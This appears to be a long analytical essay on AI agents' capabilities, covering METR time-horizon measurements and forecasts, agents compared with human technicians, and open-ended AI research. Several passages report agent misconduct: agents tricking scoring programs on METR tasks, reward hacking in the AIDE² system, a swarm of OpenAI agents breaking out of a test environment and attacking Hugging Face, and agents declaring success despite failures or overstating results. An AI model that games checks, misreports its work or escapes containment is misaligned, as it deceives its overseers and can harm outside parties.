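Claude Opus 4.5's time horizons on METR's original tasks are 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, and these two points determine its whole curve. The formula gives 80% at 27 minutes only if (27/289)^*b* equals one quarter, so *b* is about 0.585. For a 40-hour (2,400-minute) task, (2,400/289)^0.585 is about 3.45, so the predicted chance of success is 1/4.45, or about 22%.

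It is accurate to say both that this model handles tasks of nearly five hours and that people can rely on it only for tasks of less than half an hour. The curve also implies that it would finish a full week's work more than one time in five, although hardly any of METR's tasks were long enough to check that. These figures differ so much because success declines slowly as tasks get longer. Doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by only about a third.

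The amount of progress people see also depends on the success rate they require. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% time horizon, while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. The model had improved mainly on the longer tasks, so it offered little improvement to someone who wanted an agent to do short jobs reliably.

### The series so far

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of those results, followed by two later measurements.

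| Model | Date | 50% horizon | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min – 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5.3–66 h |
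| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 h | 8.5–55 h |

From GPT-4 to Mythos, the horizon doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four and a half months. METR's own fits, which use all the leading models, give a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 onwards, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

The shortest of these doubling times is the least certain. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, so changing the tasks made progress look more than a fifth faster. The new suite lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the suite an improvement but says it had no rigid rule for choosing the tasks.

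In March 2026, METR made another correction, fixing a mistake in the regularisation, a setting that restrains how closely a fitted curve follows the data. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which amounts to less than six weeks of progress at a doubling time of four months. The first five rows of the table are from before the fix.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did worse where the work called for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that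 take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and a "work week" is a loose unit, so they deserve less weight than the table.

### Why the measure hit its ceiling

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives this as one reason not to take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

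The intervals widened as a result. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Mythos in May, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which is why the Mythos figure comes with "at least".

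Some forecasters have tried to get around the ceiling by converting other scores into hours. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd made a similar estimate from Anthropic's version of the index and concluded that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The conversion may be good within the range where METR has measured both quantities, but Todd extended it beyond that range, where nobody had yet been able to check it.

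Cheating adds to the uncertainty, because METR has to decide how to count a run in which the agent tricked the scoring program. Suppose an agent solves 15 of the 31 long tasks without cheating, cheats on six and fails the other ten. Its success rate is 48% if cheating counts as failure, 68% if it counts as success and 60% if METR drops those six tasks. On a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.5, the gap between 48% and 68% corresponds to a fourfold difference in the horizon.

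This problem became acute in June 2026, when METR got three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust. No scoring method suits every purpose. Counting cheating as failure understates an agent's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. But anyone who wants to hand research over to agents should count it as failure, because a faked result is no use to them and may take days to discover.

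### When would agents reach a month?

Kwa and colleagues predicted in March 2025 that, if the trend carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Extrapolating from later measurements gives a much earlier date.

A working month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by twelve), which is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, or about 3.4 doublings. Multiplying 3.4 by the doubling time and counting forward from March 2026 gives the projected date. The table shows this date for three doubling times: the 89 days METR found for the period since 2024, four months, and 207 days, which is close to the long-run pace. It also includes projections for the 80% horizon of Mythos, which METR put at 3 hours 6 minutes, and for Astra, if a "work week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours in September 2026.

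| Doubling time | Mythos, 50% | Mythos, 80% | Astra, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | August 2027 | March 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | February 2028 | May 2027 |
| 207 days | February 2028 | June 2029 | November 2027 |

Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% delays the date when agents can finish month-long tasks by seven to sixteen months. The uncertainty about Mythos's horizon shifts that date about as much. If its true horizon was 8.5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, agents would reach a month in August 2027, assuming the horizon doubles every four months. If it was 55 hours, they should have reached a month in September 2026, but METR's November figures don't show that they did.

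Those November figures also allow a rough test of the different doubling rates. By early September, when OpenAI began to release Astra, the horizon would have grown from 16 hours to about 61 if it doubled every 89 days, about 43 if it doubled every four months, and about 29 if it doubled every 207 days. A work week of 40 hours is closest to the four-month pace. This is weak evidence against the fastest extrapolations, because 16 hours was a lower limit and METR had changed its tasks in between. In January, Cotra gave only a 20% chance that the horizon would pass 40 hours by the end of 2026, and it had about reached that by September. Her revised guess in March of more than 100 hours looks too high so far.

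The dates in the table assume that the doubling time stays constant, that month-long tasks are like METR's existing ones, only longer, and that a person's working time is still a good measure of difficulty at that length. The last assumption is doubtful. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that can't easily be split up, so it would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. Much of an engineer's month might likewise be a bundle of shorter tasks, which agents could take over before their horizon reaches 167 hours. Other month-long projects depend on what the engineer learned in the previous year, and agents might not be able to do those until after the dates in the table.

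### Are the tasks too tidy?

METR's tasks have clear goals, and a program can check the answers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they therefore provide almost no evidence about whether AI could replace knowledge workers. Most of his evidence comes from METR itself, where Kwa and colleagues listed several ways their tasks differ from real work. The agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and few tasks punish a single mistake. Automatic scoring also rules out most questions that require sensible value judgements.

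METR accepts much of this. It found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Its time estimates are for someone like a new hire or a freelance contractor, who starts out knowing nothing about the project. Somebody who already knows the code would finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do whatever an experienced employee gets done in a day.

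The effect on the forecast depends on whether the gap between METR's tasks and real work is stable. Naam puts the difference between a generally skilled programmer and an expert in the particular field at up to tenfold. If real tasks were always ten times harder for agents than their length suggested, the horizon would need another 3.3 doublings, and agents would reach month-long tasks about 13 months later at the four-month pace. That would be a real delay, but it wouldn't move the forecast from 2027 to 2050. If the gap keeps growing, no fixed correction will be enough. Naam thinks it is growing, and points to OpenAI's estimate that agents succeeded on 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

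Witkin's other complaint is that METR timed too few people and drew them from a biased sample. If METR's contractors took twice as long as typical engineers on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would not change. The trend would be wrong only if the percentage error varied with task length. METR can't rule that out, because its longest tasks have the fewest measured times.

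A time horizon measured on software tasks also doesn't carry over to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to fields such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less reliable data. It found similar exponential growth, but at very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. This is a strong objection to using the chart to predict when general intelligence will arrive, but a weaker one to using it for automated AI research, because the chart's tasks come from software and machine learning, as does much of an AI company's work.

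### Is half the time good enough?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the excitement over Mythos, Gary Marcus objects to the 50% success bar. He points out that reliability has always been the main problem with generative AI, and that a test which accepts failure half the time doesn't address it. He also sees nothing alarming in the claim that Mythos had "broken" the chart, because there was plenty of room left at 80% success and more at 95%.

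The fitted curves support him, to the extent that they can be trusted at high success rates. They give horizons too short to justify leaving an agent unsupervised with work like a company's payroll. For Opus 4.5, the curve from the worked example gives a horizon of about two minutes at 95% success and seven seconds at 99%. The same calculation for Mythos, using 16 hours as its 50% horizon, gives about half an hour at 95% and four minutes at 99%.

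METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. An agent that fails two tasks in a hundred misses the 99% threshold, even if both failures were due to faulty scoring. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the others, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. Marcus is right that no one has the data to confirm this. But the 80% horizon rose from 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos in about four months, which is evidence that reliability is improving, though METR changed the tasks in between.

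The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is also an average, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learns which jobs belong in the first group can get a success rate much higher than 50%. Retrying jobs in the second group won't help.

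Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends largely on how hard it is to check the work. Say a task takes an engineer 16 hours, an agent succeeds half the time, and checking its answer takes one hour. The engineer always spends the hour checking but does the task only when the agent fails, so they spend nine hours on average instead of 16. If checking takes eight hours, the agent saves no time. The 50% horizon is therefore informative about coding with good tests, but much less informative about work whose mistakes are found months later. For a company that wants agents to run research without people, the 80% column of the table is the better guide, and even that may overstate how long a task they can handle.

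Marcus adds that much of the recent progress probably came from tools around the model, such as code interpreters and programs that check answers, and less from larger models. The source of the progress makes no difference to an employer, but it could matter for the forecast, because a company can add a code interpreter only once and the gain might not repeat.

### Will the trend bend?

No exponential trend lasts forever. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It didn't adopt an S-shaped curve, which grows quickly and then levels off, because it saw no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data can move the predicted plateau a long way. That is a fair reason for not drawing one, but it also means that the good exponential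 fit so far provides little information about when growth will slow.

The 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives the most specific argument for a slowdown. It estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning. Companies used to devote very little of their computing power to reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount many times over without building much new hardware. Once it takes up a sizeable fraction of the total, the amount can grow only about as fast as the total does. The post predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, but still suggested a median of three years to AGI.

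The slowdown hadn't happened by November 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold growth a year, the same pace as in the post. It could still come in 2027. Even if it had begun the day OpenAI released Astra, and the horizon had returned to doubling every 207 days, agents would still reach a horizon of one working month at 50% success in November 2027.

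## Do agents fall short even of a human technician?

Sceptics often claim that today's agents can't do an ordinary technician's job, let alone a scientist's. Critics who publish their views usually make a narrower claim. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* cites Theo Jaffee, who pointed out that AI hasn't fully automated even the smaller research tasks at OpenAI. Karpathy dismissed agents as "slop" in October 2025, but according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he was calling them "alien tools" two months later.

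Some AI systems already have an agent in the technician's role. ARIA's *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge* describes Albert, an AI scientist made up of several agents. The Director agent chooses an experiment, and the Technician agent runs it, with instructions not to invent its own research plan.

An employer would expect a human technician to carry out a specified procedure, work unsupervised for days, notice when something has gone wrong, and report truthfully. Human technicians sometimes fail at each of these, so an agent doesn't need a perfect record to match them. Unfortunately, most of the evidence either compares agents with expert engineers or includes no human comparison.

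### Agents against experts

METR built RE-Bench in 2024 to compare agents with people on machine-learning engineering. It has seven environments, each with some starting code and a score to improve. One task is to make a training script run faster while still giving the same result. Another is to restore the performance of a language model whose internal table of words has been scrambled. A third is to find the best settings for a large training run, using only much smaller runs as evidence.

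METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The starting code scores 0 on METR's scale and a strong reference solution scores 1. The experts matched or beat the reference in 24% of their attempts and made no measurable progress in 18%.

The best agents did better than the experts when time was short, but the experts gained much more from extra hours. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Both sides could split their time into separate attempts and keep the best one, so the human result at 32 hours is the best of four eight-hour attempts. Agents tried out solutions more than ten times as fast as people, and one wrote a faster program for a graphics chip than any of the experts did.

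Those agents ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are now about two years old. METR has since included the RE-Bench tasks in its time-horizon suite, on which Mythos reached a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, twice the length of the experts' sessions. A horizon averages over many kinds of task, so Mythos might not beat the experts in every environment. Still, the experts' lead at eight hours is too old to count against current agents.

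Newer evidence comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without breaking it, which a fixed set of tests confirms. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours of work to reach 4x.

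The task stayed the same, so the improvement can't come from an easier test. The comparison with people is less exact, because Anthropic estimates how long a researcher needs to reach a 4x speedup, not how far the same person would get in a month. Speedups also multiply, so going from 4x to 52x takes fewer than four doublings and doesn't mean thirteen times as much skill. Even so, Mythos is far ahead of what most employers would expect from a technician in a day.

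A technician also has to repeat other people's work. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and check that the results match. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to a perfect score fifteen months later.

Starting from the paper alone is harder. In *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, a researcher describes asking models to re-implement his old workshop paper, whose program evolves three-dimensional shapes to match a word such as "elephant". The original code is only about 500 lines long. Newer models understood a one-line request and could fetch the paper themselves, but they still had trouble downloading and using CLIP, the existing model that scores the shapes. They also made false assumptions to get around errors and judged the resulting pictures badly. This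 was one person's informal test, and he expected those problems to disappear within the year. Such difficulties are typical of technical work, though, because technicians spend much of their day dealing with equipment that doesn't work as described in the instructions.

When the equipment works and a program can measure the result, an agent may do better than the person who designed the experiment. Karpathy had spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, an agent then found adjustments he had missed in one night of work, including some that affect one another. He doubts that such gains will carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure.

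Engineers have also given agents much larger specified jobs, such as porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. A port has to behave like the original, so the old program defines most of what the new one should do, and its tests catch many of the mistakes. The agent has to work accurately for a long time, but it rarely has to choose a goal. A port can also pass every test and still behave differently from the original in cases nobody thought to test, which limits how far anyone can trust the result.

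In a similar example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors in the company's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, mostly because fixing other people's bugs means learning a lot of unfamiliar code. That is one engineer's guess about work nobody would have attempted by hand. But the example does show that agents can finish a very large job if it consists of many small pieces and people can check each one.

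### The research intern at OpenAI

Results from everyday research at OpenAI look much less impressive. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 works on clearly specified tasks under human direction, so it may get a lot of help. People intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeed without any help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

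| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that serve models to users | 25% |

Critics could cite the 35% because a supervisor who has designed an experiment would naturally ask a technician to start the run, and OpenAI's agents usually couldn't do this alone. Agents may have done better at monitoring partly because it is easier, since launching a large run can involve many systems that have to work together. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. The figures would understate progress if researchers began delegating harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that suit agents.

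OpenAI's September figures also depend on an AI judge, a classifier that estimated how long each task would take a person and decided whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Anthropic, which uses an AI judge too, reports a much higher success rate. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without corrections in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended engineering problems, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic grouped its sessions by how open-ended they were and OpenAI grouped its tasks by length, so nobody can tell from these numbers which company has the better agents.

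Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's data as evidence that agents are far from automating research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he noted that without help they completed only 86% of tasks under 15 minutes, and he put their 80% time horizon at roughly 15 minutes for January to July. His November update gives nine minutes for Google and about 16 for OpenAI, after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He notes that converting general benchmark scores into hours would predict a horizon 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

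METR's formula for the success curve shows how agents could double their success on long tasks while Naam's figure hardly moved. If the typical tasks in OpenAI's two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoint of each range, then between the curves fitted to the March and October figures, the task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time rises from about 51 minutes to about 2 hours 13 minutes. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16.

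On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6 times in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only a quarter. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data, but they are close to Naam's own figures. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much more likely to finish a hard task without becoming much more dependable on easy ones. That is consistent with both an optimist's account of 2026 and a manager's complaint that somebody still has to check everything.

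Naam's comparison lacks a figure for people. OpenAI hasn't published how often a new engineer would finish the same 15-minute tasks without asking anyone a question. Many of these tasks concern internal systems that nobody outside the company has seen, so a newcomer would need help with them too. The agents' 86% is a serious weakness if a human technician would manage 95% alone, but it puts them ahead if the technician would manage 80%.

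The closest thing to a direct comparison is a small survey. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The respondents work for the company that makes the model, and an agent has advantages unrelated to skill, such as being available at any hour. Still, their answer is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are worse than a technician overall.

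OpenAI also has an index of how well its models can contribute to AI research. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% in July 2026, against 41.7% for GPT-5.5. According to 虎嗅网, the index covers work such as troubleshooting research systems, speeding up programs for graphics chips and running machine-learning experiments. OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them, so the 57.9% isn't a pass rate or the share of a researcher's job that AI can do. The increase suggests that OpenAI's models are getting better at tasks the company cares about, but outsiders can't tell whether those tasks resemble a technician's.

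### Days without supervision

Time horizons measure how hard a task an agent can finish, so they don't show how long it can work alone. An employer would want to know whether an agent started on Monday and left alone will have produced sound work by Friday.

Agents have done this under favourable conditions. 虎嗅网 describes AIDE², an automated research system that ran unattended for eight days and picked out seven successive improved versions of itself. The improvements carried over to tasks it hadn't seen, and reward hacking became rarer but didn't stop. However, the people who set it up had fixed the boundaries in advance and kept some tests hidden to weed out versions that had only learned to exploit the visible ones.

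*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger trial, reported in a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. Over twelve weeks, 35 laboratories let agents carry out 936 studies and share them on a common server. People supplied hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code, debug or edit the papers. Most of the experiments trained or examined small language models, so a computer could rerun them. The agents produced a great deal of work with little human attention, but running many short studies is less demanding than running a single experiment correctly for weeks.

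OpenAI's researchers often leave agents unwatched for shorter stretches, if only because they run too many to follow closely. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that by mid-October, more than two-thirds of these researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least sixteen. Since agents finish only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, a researcher who comes back at the end of the day should expect to find most jobs of that length unfinished or wrong. Naam adds that in Anthropic's data on its own research, AI completed no tasks fully autonomously, though Claude took part in more than 90% of them.

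Agents have also run real businesses, where nobody has tidied up the task beforehand. Wiblin's 80,000 Hours episode covers several of these experiments, including a café and a shop whose AI managers had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He concludes that models still struggle with complex real-world work, and considers the difference between clean and messy tasks one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

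An unattended agent can also do harm that would be very unusual for a human technician. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). In response, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that its training runs used, then restored it with tighter restrictions. The agents were able to persist at a task, but a company can't leave a system like this alone for a week unless it can rule out that kind of behaviour.

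### Noticing that something is wrong

Agents are good at diagnosing a fault once somebody has pointed it out. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days of work.

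Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026 as people asked agents instead, and one team stopped holding office hours. The agents' 79% success at monitoring training runs also suggests they can do some of a technician's work, although a monitor that misses one problem in five could let an expensive run go to waste.

However, a fault that produces a plausible result is harder to notice than a crash, and the evidence on whether agents catch such faults is mixed. When Anthropic went back over past incidents on its website, it found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That would have been useful, since the company's engineers had missed all of those bugs the first time, but the review would still have missed about two-thirds.

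In the study Maier describes, agents found hidden faults mainly when they looked at the code. One agent edited a journal that other agents wrote for. When its referees ran out of credit, it read the code behind three waiting papers and within 15 minutes had found a serious problem in all three. One paper's program looked up the answers it was supposed to be checking, and another's replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the authors had openly described the limitation.

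Another agent turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. These tests overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major (about half) and 24 of the 120 they had called minor (one in five). A supervisor could use such a referee to decide what to check, but couldn't rely on its judgments without checking them.

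Agents can also misread or ignore their own results. Some agents in Maier's account plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and presented the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a similar weakness in chemistry. Researchers gave agents tasks such as identifying the chemicals in a mystery solution, and let them run experiments through software tools. The researchers reviewed the work step by step and found that the agents ignored evidence they had collected themselves. A good technician who sees the wrong colour in a test tube stops to find out why, and this is the habit that agents most often seem to lack.

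### Telling the truth about the results

In the 936 studies, the agents kept a record linking 1.92 million reported figures to their source files, and when other agents recalculated headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. An agent can copy every number correctly and still give a false account of its work, but 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory openly corrected something they had claimed before the paper came out, making 32 corrections in total. Only 22.6% of the studies reported that their main hypothesis had held up, so the agents weren't simply announcing success.

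Less than two minutes after the journal editor's warning, another agent checked its own paper and found that the answers had leaked into its test. It withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

The agents went wrong when they interpreted their results. Among 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. Suppose a new training method raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 65%, and an agent tests the old and new methods on 100 problems each. The agent would miss the improvement about nine times out of ten, because chance variation is large in a test of that size. It could truthfully report that it found no significant difference, but not that the method doesn't work. The agents' journal also flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of the papers it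 received.

People exaggerate too. In the preprint, two AI judges rated 202 of the agents' papers and 202 similar human preprints without knowing who had written them, and scored the agents about two points higher out of ten for matching their claims to their evidence. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The judges also read only text, and all 21 text-only setups tested elsewhere in the study failed a simple check with scrambled words. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that agents are either more or less honest than human researchers.

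Older agents were clearly worse than a human technician. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes six agents, built with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, that tried to turn four research ideas into papers and failed at three. The agents drifted from the plan when the work got difficult and declared success despite obvious failures, which would soon get a technician fired if it happened regularly.

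Newer models still sometimes produce work that looks finished but is wrong. OpenAI's researchers told the company that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Infobae adds that some of them called part of the output "AI slop" and said it needed close review before anyone used it in a larger run. Similar evidence comes from METR, which had difficulty scoring GPT-5.6 Sol because its time horizon changed with the treatment of cheating, and from agents that failed to reproduce a published method and then overstated what they had achieved. A convincing but wrong result can waste weeks because other people build on it, whereas a supervisor loses only a few minutes to an obvious failure.

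### Work with the hands

Many technicians spend their day handling samples, instruments and machines, which software can't do by itself. Dnews' *Γιατί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη δεν μπορεί να κάνει καλή επιστήμη χωρίς τους επιστήμονες* gives the example of Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit FutureHouse that searched for treatments for a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, chose candidate drugs and designed the experiments. People acted as its technicians, carrying out the experiments in the laboratory and giving the results back to Robin, which planned the next round.

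Robots can take over some of this work. In Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, Ginkgo Bioworks demonstrates carts with robotic arms and barcode scanners that it can rearrange and program to repeat a sequence of laboratory steps. An agent connected to such equipment can run a real experiment. But somebody has to install the carts, and a person can notice a leaking tube even if nobody thought to put a sensor on it.

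The gap between agents and human technicians matters a lot for tests of general intelligence that include physical tasks, such as the model-car assembly on Metaculus, and for any claim that AI could soon do every job. Definitions limited to cognitive work exclude most of what a technician does, but would still include the judgement used to decide whether a sample looks right. The gap also limits how much AI can speed up biology or materials science.

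AI research depends much less on manual work than most experimental sciences do. Its experiments are programs and its instruments are mostly other programs, so an agent with access to the computers can start a run, watch it and measure the outcome. People still have to build data centres and replace broken hardware, which can delay research. But a laboratory could automate the work of all its researchers and engineers while still employing people to look after the machines.

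### Four verdicts

Agents can carry out a specified procedure at least as well as a technician when the tools work and a program can check the result. On tasks like Anthropic's training code, they do much better than skilled researchers. They are much less reliable at ordinary jobs in a company's own systems. It is unclear whether a technician would do better at those jobs, because there is no data on how often people need help with them.

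Agents don't yet match a human technician at working unattended for days. AIDE² shows that they can do this inside a carefully built sandbox, but a technician doesn't need one, and a company that knows about the attack on Hugging Face has good reason to require one for agents.

Agents diagnose a known fault faster than most people could, and they are good at checking code against claims when asked. They are weaker at suspecting a fault without being prompted, which a supervisor relies on when nobody else is watching the experiment.

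Agents come closest to falling short of a human technician in reporting truthfully. Their figures are usually accurate when they have to cite a file for every number, but their statements about what the figures mean, or whether the job is finished, still need checking. A laboratory can reduce this problem by requiring the code and raw output with every report. It would then be treating the agent as a fast, knowledgeable technician whose word it doesn't accept, and its researchers could hand over only as much work as they had time to check.

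## Can agents do open-ended AI research?

Unlike a technician, someone doing open-ended research has to choose the hypothesis, decide what evidence would settle it and notice when to give up. Critics who accept that agents can do the engineering often argue that agents lack the judgement, or research taste, to do this.

Usage figures from the companies can't settle whether agents can do open-ended research. High-level planning is still a very small part of what agents do at OpenAI. Agents may be bad at it, but researchers may also have kept that work for themselves because they enjoy it or are accountable for it. Experiments in which an agent gets a research question and has to answer it without help provide better evidence.

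### Peer review as a test

One way to test an AI researcher is to submit its papers to a conference. Sakana AI did this in 2025 with AI Scientist-v2, which came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote up the results. Three of its manuscripts went through double-blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

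Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that getting a paper accepted is weak evidence of research ability. NeurIPS, one of the most influential AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a worthless paper has a 10% chance of getting in, ten worthless papers have a 65% chance of producing at least one acceptance. Sakana AI did disclose all three of its attempts, but one acceptance from three workshop submissions is weak evidence of how often the system does good research.

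The usual alternative is a benchmark that a program can score, and agents do well on some of these. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system that beat the best published result on 6 of 20 research tasks. On a set of data-science competitions, the system reached an average percentile rank of 81.5% after 24 hours, rising only to 83.1% after 72. These results are impressive, but success was defined in advance for these tasks, and the critics' argument is about research where nobody has yet decided what counts as success.

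### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted open-ended questions whose answers weren't online or in any model's training data. They found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, gave an agent each paper's central research question, and asked the papers' authors to grade the agent's work. They call this a shadow evaluation.

One question was whether a researcher can break a language model's "persona" (a stable pattern of behaviour, such as a formal or cautious manner) into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits are independent, and at least one test of whether they affect behaviour it hadn't trained the model for.

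The other question concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change harmlessly. It also had to explain why its method suits this type of model in particular.

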